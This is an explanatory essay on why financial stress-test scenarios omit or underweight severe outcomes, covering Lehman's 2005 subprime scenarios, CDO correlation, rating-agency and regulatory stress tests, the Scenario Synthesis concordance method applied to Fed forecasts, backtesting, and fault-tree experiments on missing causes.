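Raising the meltdown's probability from 5% to 20% quadruples the expected loss on the 12–16% slice, because the slice's value depends entirely on whether the meltdown happens. A buyer who accepted the 5% weight would have paid far too much if 20% was right.

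The top slice has an expected loss of zero whatever the weights, since no scenario has a loss above 17.1%. Only a more severe scenario could change that. If the meltdown loss were 22%, the top slice would lose 2.5% of its value in that scenario. With the meltdown still weighted at 5%, the expected loss on the whole pool would rise only to 6.3%.

Lehman's conclusions fit this pattern. It warned in its report that the pessimistic scenario would wipe out the lowest-rated slices, and that the meltdown scenario would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated. The highest-rated (AAA) slices often had more than 20% of the pool beneath them to absorb losses.

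### What happened to the loans

The meltdown estimate turned out to be quite accurate. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues compared it with market prices for insuring similar securities, which implied losses of 17% to 22%. Foote and colleagues reported that by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on a group of deals made up largely of loans from the second half of 2005.

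The two papers differ on how well the meltdown scenario matched house prices. The 2008 paper calls the actual fall slightly worse than the scenario's 5% a year, while the 2012 paper calls the scenario optimistic. Much of the difference is due to the passage of time. The 2008 paper looked at the three years after August 2005, which began with prices still rising. From the fourth year, the scenario had prices growing by 5% a year, which would have returned them to their August 2005 level by late 2011, when national prices were actually near their lowest point.

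Gerardi and colleagues separate two possible mistakes with a simple identity. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

An analyst could misjudge the first term on the right, which is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, or the second, which is how those prices move.

Most of the banks' analysts understood the first term well. In April 2006, one bank found that 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen by 6%, but only 2% in Bakersfield, California, where they had risen by 88%. Extended to a 20% fall in prices, that bank's estimates would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would fall behind and that investors would lose 4% within two years. The actual figures for a comparable set of deals were 39% and 4.27%.

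Gerardi and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could have learned the relationship between house prices and foreclosures from older data. They fitted a model to Massachusetts home purchases from 2000 to 2004, when almost no owner owed more than the house was worth, and then gave it the actual later prices. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who bought in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. Extending the data back to 1990, which added a regional slump, made the forecasts worse, mainly because the longer sample implied a smaller extra risk for subprime buyers. An analyst could therefore have foreseen a large rise in foreclosures if prices fell, though not its full size.

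### Securities built from the middle slices

The Lehman table covered losses on the original securities, but much of the damage to banks came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) built out of those securities. To make a CDO, banks bought 90 to 100 lower-rated slices from different deals, mostly rated BBB, pooled them, and divided the pool into new slices, many of which were rated AAA.

Foote and colleagues report that less than 10% of the AAA slices of private mortgage securities created in 2006 lost money. About 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs built from such securities that year lost money.

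The analysts who valued CDOs used past market data, rather than a model of the underlying mortgages, to estimate how often BBB slices got into trouble together. The slices rarely did in those data, but the data included no nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit nearly all the slices at once.

The estimated risk of a CDO depends heavily on how likely its holdings are to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. If all the slices fail in a meltdown and at no other time, it is 5%. The CDO analysts assumed a low correlation rather than independence, so their estimates would have been between these figures.

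The scenarios used for CDOs left out a nationwide fall in house prices, although other analysts, sometimes at the same bank, had already described one. Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB slices, while the bank was creating CDOs from such slices and investing heavily in them.

### Worst cases that stopped too early

Other scenario sets excluded any fall in house prices. In a December 2005 report from Bank E, one of five banks that Gerardi and colleagues studied and refer to by letter, the worst case was house-price growth of 0% to 5% a year. The low end of that range matched the first three years of Lehman's pessimistic scenario.

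In June 2005, an analyst at Bank A wrote that the bank didn't project losses for house price falls of more than 2.5%, because its data contained no meaningful price declines and few loans close to the full value of the house. This was a reasonable warning about the model, but it left the bank without a loss estimate for the outcomes that mattered most. By December, the bank had calculated losses for a much larger fall, so the lack of data didn't make such estimates impossible.

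A regulator's stress test had a similar problem. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used the test to help decide how much capital was needed by the two companies it supervised, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are government-sponsored and buy and guarantee mortgages. The tests ran from 2002 to 2008, according to Roland (2015), *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds*. The government took control of both companies in September 2008.

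In *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examine the part of OFHEO's stress test that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform. They fault OFHEO for never updating the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and for using a house-price scenario that wasn't severe enough.

The companies only had to survive the scenario OFHEO chose, so a mild scenario led to a low capital requirement. The outdated model could also have understated losses, even with a larger price fall, if newer loans defaulted more readily than the older loans on which its estimates were based.

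### Large falls with small losses

Standard & Poor's, one of the main credit-rating agencies, did test a severe fall in house prices. In September 2005, it assumed that prices would drop by 30% over two years for half the loans in a pool and by 10% for the other half. The average fall was 20%, compared with about 14% over three years in Lehman's meltdown scenario.

Yet Standard & Poor's estimated a loss of only 5.82%. Lehman had put the loss at 5.6% in its base case, which assumed that house prices would rise by about 5% a year. Standard & Poor's concluded that every slice rated investment grade (BBB or better) would avoid both default and downgrade.

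Some of the test's economic assumptions were mild. Growth would slow without a recession, the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates to 2.75%, and a strong recovery would follow in 2008. In May 2006, Standard & Poor's repeated the test with a small recession and without the rate cut or the strong recovery. It still predicted no downgrades for A-rated slices or for most BBB slices.

What people didn't know at the time explains only part of this omission. In December 2005, Bank A ran the original Standard & Poor's scenario through its own model and got a loss more than twice the agency's. Its analysts wrote that the agency's numbers greatly understated the risk. Gerardi and colleagues find that the agency's estimate for the first three years, about 3.4%, was in line with the early data. The agency's error was mainly in its estimate of later losses.

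A large price fall could also appear to do little damage in a bank's forecast of its own earnings. Lehman Brothers' *Securitized Products Businesses* (2005), a presentation to Standard & Poor's in October, included a stress test with house prices down 10% in 2006 and 20% by 2008. Lehman expected to lose $285 million of revenue from making loans and $120 million from packaging them into securities, but to gain $200 million from trading, partly in distressed loans. After costs and taxes, the projected reduction in earnings was $52 million, or about 2% of the firm's profits over the previous year.

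The calculation assumed that Lehman would gain market share as rivals' products disappeared, and that it could cut costs quickly. It covered revenue from lending, packaging and trading, but had no separate line for a fall in the value of the $28.5 billion of mortgages and related securities on Lehman's books. Lehman described these as hedged and expected to sell almost all of them within about two months, which was reasonable as long as there was demand for them.

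By June 2008, Lehman had reported $8.2 billion of mortgage-related losses, according to figures that Foote and colleagues reproduce. That is more than 150 times the stress-test figure. The comparison isn't exact, since the business had changed after 2005 and the two numbers measure different things, but a slightly worse fall in house prices can't explain so large a gap. The scenario included a large fall in house prices but left out a market in which Lehman couldn't sell its holdings at a good price.

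Using many more scenarios didn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2005, Moody's, another rating agency, began developing a model for subprime securities that ran each pool of loans through 1,250 simulated economic scenarios. According to a 2010 staff interview by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's first estimated the model from historical data, then adjusted it until its predicted losses matched the views of the agency's mortgage analysts. It adjusted the losses again to decide how much protection an AAA slice needed.

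Expert adjustment can improve a model whose data are thin. But it also meant the 1,250 scenarios weren't an independent check on the analysts. If the analysts underestimated losses, the adjusted model would too.

### Was a 5% weight too low?

The meltdown in Lehman's table happened, or something slightly worse did. That is some evidence that 5% was the wrong weight, but not proof. Suppose that, before the crash, someone thought there was a 90% chance that 5% was the right weight and a 10% chance that it should have been 20%. The crash was four times as likely if the right weight was 20%, so the odds after the crash are 0.90 × 0.05 to 0.10 × 0.20, or 45 to 20. The chance that 5% was right falls from 90% to about 69%.

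Other banks' forecasts add little evidence, because they were all about the same national housing market. If five banks gave a crash a low probability, one crash is still only one test of their forecasts. There is also a selection problem, since people still read the Lehman table because the meltdown happened, and few would have looked for a similar table from a year when prices rose.

Hindsight can make the warning signs look clearer than they were. Thomas, Hennessey and colleagues (2010), four members of the inquiry commission, observe that bubbles always seem easy to identify afterwards, but that experts disagree about whether they exist while they are forming.

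By August 2005, a widely circulated calculation by the economist Robert Shiller had put growth in US house prices from 1890 to 2004 at less than 1% a year after inflation. With inflation of about 3%, that is less than 4% a year in nominal terms. Lehman's scenarios, weighted by probability, averaged 5.1% growth a year over the first three years. Foote and colleagues judge even the base case optimistic by historical standards and the two better scenarios almost euphoric.

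Shiller's figure supports lower average growth, but it doesn't show how much weight the meltdown should get. Moving 11 percentage points of probability from the base case to the meltdown would lower Lehman's average to 4% and raise the meltdown's weight to 16%. Moving 10 points from the aggressive to the pessimistic scenario would also lower the average to 4%, but would leave the meltdown at 5%.

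The recent boom was a stronger reason to expect a fall. House prices had grown by only 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, then by more than 7% a year over the next five years. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager whose firm made $15 billion betting against subprime mortgages, used this comparison to estimate that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their old trend.

The quoted growth rates imply a fall closer to a quarter after inflation. Over three years with 3% inflation, prices would have fallen by about 16% in money terms, slightly more than in Lehman's meltdown scenario. But prices could also have returned to trend by staying flat for about six years while inflation and normal growth caught up, which would have been closer to Lehman's pessimistic scenario. The data gave good reason to expect trouble but didn't show how quickly it would come.

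Some evidence also supported a low weight. Bank A noted in December 2005 that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and that past regional falls had come with deep regional recessions. Few economists were predicting a national recession. Bank E's analysts disputed part of this argument in November, saying the price record looked so good only because it ignored inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices had fallen many times.

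Economists also disagreed about house prices. Gerardi and colleagues cite work by Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai, and by McCarthy and Peach, that found prices reasonable, and more pessimistic work by Gallin, and by Davis, Lehnert and Martin. They conclude that at the start of 2005 a person could be genuinely convinced that nominal prices wouldn't fall substantially.

Lehman put 30% on house prices growing at least 8% a year and 5% on any fall. That balance is hard to defend after five years of exceptional growth. An analyst could doubt that prices would fall and still give a fall more than a 5% chance, and serious disagreement among experts is usually a reason to spread the weights out. But the evidence supports a weight somewhat above 5% more clearly than it supports any particular number, and a careful analyst could have chosen 10% and still been surprised by what followed.

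### What a standard forecasting model would have shown

Statistical models offer another way to judge the scenarios. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, asked what a bank's risk managers would have found if they had applied ordinary methods to house-price data up to June 2005. He used an autoregressive model, which predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's:

yₜ = a + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

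Here yₜ is growth in quarter t, a is a constant, and εₜ is a random shock. The coefficient ρ measures how much of one quarter's growth carries over to the next. Löffler simulated 100,000 paths to the third quarter of 2008 and looked at the worst 1% and 0.1%.

The results depended on the data used. With the Case-Shiller index, which began in 1987, prices stayed roughly flat even in the 0.1% case. Most of that period was a boom, and the estimated ρ was 0.918, so the model projected that fast growth would persist. Löffler argues that a careful risk manager would have distrusted this result, because a statistical test couldn't rule out growth that kept accelerating.

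Löffler then used OFHEO's own house-price index, which began in 1975, and adjusted it for inflation. The estimated ρ fell to 0.527, and the worst cases became much worse. By the third quarter of 2008, the 1% case was 2% below the actual index. Banks commonly plan for losses with a probability of 0.1% a year, so he concludes that their standards required them to prepare for a fall as large as the one that occurred. He blames the managers for failing to use their models or to act on the results.

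Löffler's comparison with Fannie Mae's published stress scenario supports this. The scenario assumed that prices would immediately fall 5% and then return to their long-run growth path. Fannie Mae wanted to be as safe as a company with an AA credit rating, whose chance of default over three years is less than 0.1%. But after three years its scenario was milder than the model's 3% worst case. Löffler calculates that surviving the scenario would have justified a rating of only BB+, which implies a default risk of 3.6%.

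The model is weaker evidence that Lehman gave the meltdown too low a probability. The averages in Löffler's data imply that, after inflation, the OFHEO index fell by only about 5% from mid-2005 to the third quarter of 2008. The Case-Shiller index fell by roughly a quarter. The two differ partly because the OFHEO index covers homes with mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed, which leaves out most homes with subprime loans.

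Löffler's 1% case was therefore a fall of about 7% after inflation. At the 2.65% inflation rate he used in one of his checks, prices in money terms would have ended up about where they started, as in Lehman's pessimistic scenario, which Mago and Shu weighted at 15%. Löffler's reported coefficient and volatility imply a fall of 3% to 4% in money terms for the 0.1% case, much smaller than the 14% fall in the meltdown scenario.

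He also tried a more complex model that fitted the data better and let volatility change over time. Its 1% case was 14% below the actual index, or a fall of about 11% in money terms. Even under that model, a fall as large as the meltdown would have had a probability of no more than about 1%, so Lehman's 5% was cautious by this standard.

Later prices also weaken Löffler's conclusion. He published in December 2008, but US house prices continued to fall, with some pauses, until around the start of 2012. Extended to that date, his simple model puts the 0.1% case roughly 16% below the mid-2005 level after inflation, but the OFHEO index actually fell by more than 20%. A bank that had prepared for the model's 0.1% case would have been safe for the first few years but not for the whole decline.

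The model missed the later fall partly because it uses only growth rates, not price levels. After five years of rapid increases, its forecast growth returns to the average, but nothing in the model makes the earlier price gains reverse. Paulson's comparison with the long-run trend used little more than public price data and simple arithmetic, yet it pointed to a much larger fall than the simulations did.

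## Can a missing tail be detected before the event?

Forecasters can detect a missing tail before the event only if somebody already has a probability distribution that contains it. They can then compare the scenario set with that distribution. The comparison can show that the set's recessions are too mild, but it is much worse at showing that a rare catastrophe is missing, because an outcome with a probability of 1% hardly affects how well two distributions match.

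The best-developed method for detecting a missing tail before the event is Scenario Synthesis, which Adrian and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026. They tried it on two sets of scenarios by Federal Reserve Board staff, one from December 2007, the month the US recession began, and one from December 2018, a calm period. A catastrophic outcome here means a collapse in national output like that of 2008–09.

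### Matching scenarios to a reference

The method needs a reference distribution, which gives a probability for every possible outcome. This distribution can come from a survey, a statistical model or expert judgement. In both trials the outcome was US economic growth over the following year.

The analyst first turns each scenario into a distribution. Fed staff gave only one growth figure for each scenario, so Adrian and colleagues had to assume a spread around it. In 2026 they shifted the distribution for the baseline (the Fed's term for its base case) so that its middle matched the scenario's figure. In 2025 they had used entropic tilting, which reweights the baseline's simulated outcomes as little as possible while making their median match that figure.

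The analyst then combines the curves into a weighted mixture, f, using the same kind of sum as before but with weights still to be determined.

Next, a computer looks for the weights that bring the mixture f closest to the reference p. To measure closeness, imagine that someone tosses a fair coin and draws a growth figure from f or p depending on the result. An observer sees the figure but not the coin, and works out the probability that it came from each curve. The concordance, C, is the average probability that the observer gives to the wrong curve:

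C = ∫ f(y) p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

If the curves are identical, the observer can't do better than 50:50 and C is 0.5, its maximum. If they don't overlap, C is 0. A companion paper, *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026), calls C the expected misclassification rate. Most of the scale covers curves that hardly resemble each other. Two bell curves of the same shape still have a C of about 0.40 when their centres are one standard deviation apart.

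The search also caps each scenario's weight at the baseline's and uses a small penalty to keep every weight above zero. Without the penalty, the search could put all the weight on one of two nearly identical scenarios, and a tiny change in the data could shift it to the other.

Finally, the analyst reads the remaining gap, 0.5 − C. Adrian and colleagues also report a percentage that is easier to interpret, called here the fit. It is calculated by drawing a large sample from the reference and reweighting it to resemble the mixture. The fit is 100% if the curves match, because every draw then gets equal weight, and low if a few draws get most of the weight. For a large sample, it equals 1 / ∫ [f(y)² / p(y)] dy.

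A high weight means that a scenario helps to reproduce the reference, given the other scenarios available, not that it is likely to happen.

The 2025 version also included a "backstop", an artificial scenario that has no narrative. Its median is the median of the alternative scenarios' medians. Its 15th percentile is the lowest of theirs and its 85th percentile is the highest, so it is at least as wide as any of them. If the backstop gets a large weight, the named scenarios are probably too narrow. Its weight was 27% for December 2007 and 8% for December 2018.

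The backstop's width comes from the scenarios it is meant to check. In 2007, its 15th percentile was growth of −1.0%, the same as in the worst named scenario. It can show that a set is too narrow, but it can't represent a collapse far outside the range that staff considered. Even with the backstop included, the fit for 2007 was only about 71%.

### December 2007

The Fed's baseline had the US economy growing by 1.3% between the fourth quarter of 2007 and the fourth quarter of 2008. The worst scenario, Credit Crunch, had it shrinking by 0.4%. The economy shrank by about 2.5%, according to current official figures.

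Two reference distributions existed at the time. New York Fed staff had built one by weighting their own scenarios. The other came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of growth. When Adrian and colleagues fitted smooth curves to both, the probability of negative growth was 25% in the New York Fed's distribution and 7% in the survey's.

| Scenario | Growth over 2008 | Weight against New York Fed | Weight against survey |
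|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 23.8% | 1.3% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| **Fit of the mixture** | | **69.3%** | **74.5%** |

The baseline alone had a fit of 57.9% against the New York Fed's distribution, and adding the other scenarios raised it to only 69.3%. The remaining gap in concordance was 0.070. Adrian and colleagues conclude that the downside scenarios were too mild.

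The published curves allow an estimate of how mild the worst case was. The best mixture puts the probability of negative growth at a little over 20%, close to the New York Fed's 25%. But it puts the probability of a fall of 2.5% or more at just under 1%, compared with about 8% in the New York Fed's distribution. The scenarios allowed for a recession but not one as deep as the New York Fed thought possible, so their worst case was too mild.

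The housing scenario got a weight of less than 1% just before one of the worst housing crises in US history. Its growth figure was so close to the baseline's that it added almost nothing to the mixture, so the low weight doesn't show that housing was a minor risk.

A checklist of risks wouldn't have revealed how mild the Fed's scenarios were. Herbst and colleagues sort the scenarios into six types, including financial conditions, and into four combinations of growth and inflation, but neither classification measures severity.

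The scenarios fit the survey's distribution better than the New York Fed's, even though the survey was the worse guide to what followed. The fit was better because the survey's distribution put so little probability on large falls, with only about a 0.5% chance of a fall as large as 2.5%. Most of the remaining gap was at the optimistic end, so an economist who trusted the survey would have concluded that the Fed needed a more optimistic scenario.

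The New York Fed had better information about the danger. It dealt with Wall Street firms every day and supervised the largest bank holding companies, so its staff could see strains in lending markets that hadn't yet appeared in the economic data. Scenario Synthesis could have shown the Board's staff that their scenarios were milder than New York's view, but not whose view was right.

### Why 25% is also "roughly 15%"

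The 2026 paper also puts the New York Fed's probability of negative growth at roughly 15%. Adrian and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers, but their appendix suggests an explanation.

The New York Fed printed its probabilities as a bar chart without numbers. Adrian and colleagues had Claude, an AI model, estimate the bars' heights, using the survey's known values as a check. The bars for negative growth, meaning lower average output in 2008 than in 2007, add up to between 15% and 16.5%, depending on the reading.

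The Fed's scenarios covered growth from the end of one year to the end of the next, so Adrian and colleagues used a statistical model to convert the New York Fed's figures. The converted distribution gives a probability of 25%. The same conversion raised the survey's probability from about 3% to 7%.

The two measures can differ a lot when a slump comes late in the year. Average output in 2008 was about the same as in 2007, although the economy ended the year about 2.5% smaller.

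### The Fed's model

Adrian and colleagues attribute the mild scenarios partly to the shocks staff chose and partly to FRB/US, the model used for all the domestic scenarios that December. FRB/US isn't strictly linear, but staff usually ran it in a linearised form. Adrian and colleagues note that even this form included a lower limit on interest rates, and that Fed economists later refined the simulations to produce more realistic recessions. This made only a modest difference to the downside for growth.

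A linear model can produce a deep recession if staff feed it a large enough shock, but inflation, interest rates and other variables may then move together in implausible ways. Staff would also have to add most of the damage from forced sales and bank runs by hand.

A model with a fuller account of banks didn't by itself produce a catastrophic scenario. By December 2018 the Board's staff had switched to such a model for their financial crisis scenario, but growth in that scenario was −0.7%, only slightly worse than in Credit Crunch. The baseline was higher in 2018, so the drop from it was larger (3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in Credit Crunch).

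### December 2018

For the calmer period, Adrian and colleagues used two statistical references, the New York Fed's Outlook-at-Risk and the Board's estimate of time-varying risk. Both use financial conditions, among other data, to estimate how wide and lopsided the range of possible growth is.

| Scenario | Growth over 2019 | Weight against New York Fed | Weight against Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% | 47.6% | 87.1% |
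| Financial-based recession | −0.7% | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Stronger supply side | 3.1% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Greater interest rate sensitivity | 1.5% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign slowdown | 1.6% | 16.9% | 2.2% |
| **Fit of the mixture** | | **96.0%** | **88.6%** |

Both fits are much higher than in 2007, and the economy kept growing in 2019. Adrian and colleagues took this as a sign that the scenarios covered the relevant risks. That is reasonable for growth over one year, but the fit depends on which variables the analyst includes. When they matched growth and inflation together, the fit against the New York Fed's reference fell from 96.0% to 79.9%.

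The weight on a financial recession also depends heavily on the reference distribution. It is 6.9% with the New York Fed's and 0.3% with the Board's. The Board's reference put the 5th percentile of growth at 0.7%, so it gave a recession very little probability, and including a recession scenario could barely improve the match.

### How far to trust the result

The finding for 2007 depends on the assumed spreads. Adrian and colleagues gave Credit Crunch the same spread as the baseline, although less is known about a financial crisis than about an ordinary year. If its spread were twice as wide and its weight stayed the same, the mixture's chance of a fall of at least 2.5% would rise from about 1% to about 4%. That is still half of the New York Fed's 8%, but the gap would shrink from about seven percentage points to about four. Adrian and colleagues call their approach a workaround and recommend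 that institutions produce a full distribution for each scenario.

Adrian and colleagues also left out a separate set of international simulations in the Fed staff's December 2007 briefing, one of which included a downside risk to the US. They say that this qualifies their conclusion without overturning it, but they don't give the size of the risk, so readers can't check that claim.

The rule that no scenario can outweigh the baseline also affects the fit. More Room to Grow alone had a fit of 83.2% against the survey, compared with 74.5% for the "best" mixture, because the rule required the mixture to give the baseline at least as much weight as that scenario. Part of the gap between the mixture and the survey therefore comes from the rule, not the scenarios. Against the New York Fed's reference, Credit Crunch also had the maximum weight the rule allows.

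Hindsight may also have influenced the result, because Adrian and colleagues chose both dates knowing what had happened next. Their 2025 paper compared the 2007 scenarios with Outlook-at-Risk estimates, which the New York Fed began publishing only in 2023. In 2026 they judged that method too recent to apply to 2007 and switched to references that existed at the time. The fit hardly changed, from about 71% in the first paper to 69.3% in the second, which makes the result more credible. Still, two dates are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

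It also isn't clear how low a concordance should count as a warning. The 2025 paper treats a concordance below 0.4 as a strong sign of a poor match. The December 2007 mixture scored 0.430, so it would not have been flagged.

The most serious limitation is that the reference may also lack the tail. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that if a reference gives too little probability to a disaster, a scenario about that disaster will get a low weight because of the reference's error. References do fail in this way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Board's staff stopped publishing their two-year risk estimates because they judged them unreliable. In July 2019, staff thought the risks to growth were mainly on the downside, although their one-year statistical estimates looked normal.

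Adrian and colleagues recommend running the comparison with several references and reporting the range of results. That would have helped in December 2007, when the two references disagreed sharply, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that every reference missed.

### A 1% catastrophe barely registers

Suppose there are only two outcomes, an ordinary year and a catastrophe. The reference gives the catastrophe a probability of 1%, and the scenario set gives it none. The catastrophe then adds nothing to the concordance, because the set's probability for it is zero. The ordinary year contributes

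C = (1 × 0.99) / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.4975

The maximum is 0.5, so the gap is only 0.0025. (Strictly, the method assumes that both distributions cover the same outcomes. Giving the catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance in the set would satisfy that condition and leave the result practically unchanged.)

If the set omits an outcome with probability q in the reference, the fit is 1 − q and the gap is q / (4 − 2q), or about q/4 when q is small.

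| Probability of the omitted outcome | Concordance | Gap | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4997 | 0.0003 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.4975 | 0.0025 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.4872 | 0.0128 | 95% |
| 25% | 0.4286 | 0.0714 | 75% |

The gap of 0.070 in December 2007 was about as large as the gap from omitting an outcome with a 25% probability. The December 2018 set, which passed as a good match, had a gap of 0.008 against the New York Fed's reference, more than three times the gap from omitting a catastrophe with a 1% probability. Such an omission could therefore easily be mistaken for the ordinary imperfections of a good match.

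The formula for concordance also leaves out the size of losses, so the gap is 0.0025 whether the catastrophic loss is twice that of an ordinary year or a thousand times as large. In the earlier example with ordinary losses of 1, 2 and 5, adding a loss of 100 at a probability of 1% raised the expected loss by 41%. A set could therefore have a fit of 99% and still give a badly wrong expected loss, which is the figure its users care about.

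Another weakness of the fit percentage is that it penalises overstating the tail more than understating it. If the reference gives a catastrophe 5% and the set gives it 1%, the fit is 97%. With those probabilities reversed, the fit is 86%. Concordance is about 0.493 in both cases. An institution could raise its fit by trimming its worst scenario. The asymmetry is also a reason not to read much into the difference between 69.3% and 74.5%, or between 96.0% and 88.6%.

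An analyst who has a reference can avoid most of these problems by choosing a threshold that matters, such as a 2.5% fall in output or a loss larger than a bank's capital, and comparing the scenario set's probability of a worse outcome with the reference's. For December 2007 that comparison gives 8% against 1%, which is much harder to overlook than a concordance of 0.430. The comparison still depends on the reference being right about the far tail, where there is the least evidence.

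### The Bank of England's trial

Staff at central banks have started to apply the method. In April 2026, during an energy shock from the Middle East, the Bank of England replaced its usual baseline with three scenarios. A team at the Bank then applied Scenario Synthesis to them, and Adrian and colleagues briefly describe the results.

At a three-year horizon, the mixture captured about 87% of the inflation risk in the Decision Maker Panel, a survey of UK businesses. For interest rates one year ahead, the scenarios covered roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of the distribution implied by market prices.

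That range covers the middle half of the probability distribution implied by market prices, leaving a quarter of the probability above it and a quarter below. This isn't necessarily a fault, since scenarios for monetary policy needn't reach the extremes. But anyone who treated them as the full range of interest rates would have missed outcomes with a combined probability of one half. The trial also doesn't show how the scenarios would compare with a reference that included a financial collapse, since neither a survey of businesses nor a year of market prices necessarily includes one.

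### Testing the losses every day

Scenario Synthesis checks which futures are in a set, but not whether a bank has calculated its losses in them correctly. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) proposes a way to test the losses in the scenario tables that banks and investment funds use for their trading portfolios.

Such a table might list what a portfolio would lose if share prices fell by 3% or 5%. Firms rarely test these figures, because the exact scenarios in the table almost never happen. Cai and colleagues point out, however, that some scenario happens every day. A risk manager can therefore backtest the calculation by running it on yesterday's portfolio with the market moves that actually occurred, then comparing the predicted gain or loss with the real one.

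A simulated market, where the right answer is known, illustrates the problem. The portfolio has sold an option that costs it money if a share index rises. In one scenario, interest rates go up by 0.3 percentage points and the oil price doesn't change. The standard calculation shows a gain of $3, but the true average result is a loss of $18.

The error arises because the standard method holds everything else fixed. In this market, when interest rates rise, risky companies' borrowing costs tend to fall relative to the government's, which pushes the index up. The standard method can also err in the other direction. When oil falls by 20% and rates fall by 0.3 points, it gives a loss of $71, but the true average is about $30.

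Backtesting can catch understated losses because smaller moves of the same kind happen often. If a bank's predictions are consistently too favourable on days when rates rise a little, the bank has good reason to doubt its figure for a large rise.

A good record of predicting ordinary days is much weaker evidence of accuracy on extreme ones. Suppose a bank predicts a range for each day's result and aims to be right 95% of the time. Over 1,000 days, it would hit that target exactly if its ranges contained the actual result on 950 of the 990 ordinary days and none of the 10 extreme days. Cai and colleagues warn about this weakness in one of their own methods, which widens its ranges after a miss and narrows them after a success. The method guarantees the right success rate on average over time, but not in each kind of scenario.

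Their other method estimates the range for a scenario mainly from past days that resemble it. This should do better in the tail as long as the record contains some similar days, but the method has little relevant data for a collapse unlike anything in the record.

Daily backtests also don't test the scenario weights, or losses that build up over years. A 2005 backtest of Lehman's mortgage holdings would have compared predictions with results on days when house prices were rising and buyers were easy to find. It couldn't have measured how much Lehman would lose when buyers became scarce.

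## Why are severe cases left out or given too little weight?

Forecasters leave out severe cases partly because people think little about possibilities that nobody has mentioned, and partly because banks and other institutions often gain nothing by looking for such cases. People tend to underestimate the probability of a disaster that is missing from a list, but they often overestimate the probability of a rare one that somebody has described to them. In this section, a catastrophic outcome usually means a loss large enough to make a bank insolvent, although the experiments deal with smaller misfortunes.

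### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice branches missing from a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

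The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw this tree, and two smaller groups saw versions without three of the named branches. The students divided 100 failures to start among the branches they saw. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

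A student who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' failures into "all other problems". The table compares what students assigned to that category with what they should have assigned. The last column divides the increase in that category by the total probability of the missing branches.

| Group that saw a pruned tree | People | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | Correct figure for "other" | Missing probability that reached "other" |
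|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first version | 29 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, second version | 26 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Car mechanics, first version | 16 | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches still listed. In the first student group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries.

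Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability into "other" as the students did on the same pruned tree. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics gave "other" only about half the probability it should have had.

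In a second experiment, people who saw a tree with some causes left out also judged the car less likely to fail overall. Leaving out a cause can therefore lower the estimate of the total risk.

These results apply to the "anything else" row of a scenario set. Suppose the hypothetical lender's staff, given a full list, would put 4% on a freeze in short-term funding and 1% on anything else. If the freeze isn't on the list, "anything else" should get 5%, but it would get only 1.6% at the first student group's rate of transfer and 2.6% at the mechanics' rate. Including the row therefore keeps the freeze from being left out entirely, but still gives it too little weight.

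Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a problem belongs, and put a corroded wire under "battery" when it should go under "other". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

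That trust would often be sensible, because a board member who receives a scenario set from specialists has some reason to think that they listed the main dangers. The specialists can't justify trusting their own list in the same way.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that experts overlook whole branches consists mostly of individual cases. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. But they were collecting failures, and would presumably have found some complete fault trees if they had searched for those too. Their cases therefore show that experts sometimes omit whole branches, but not how often.

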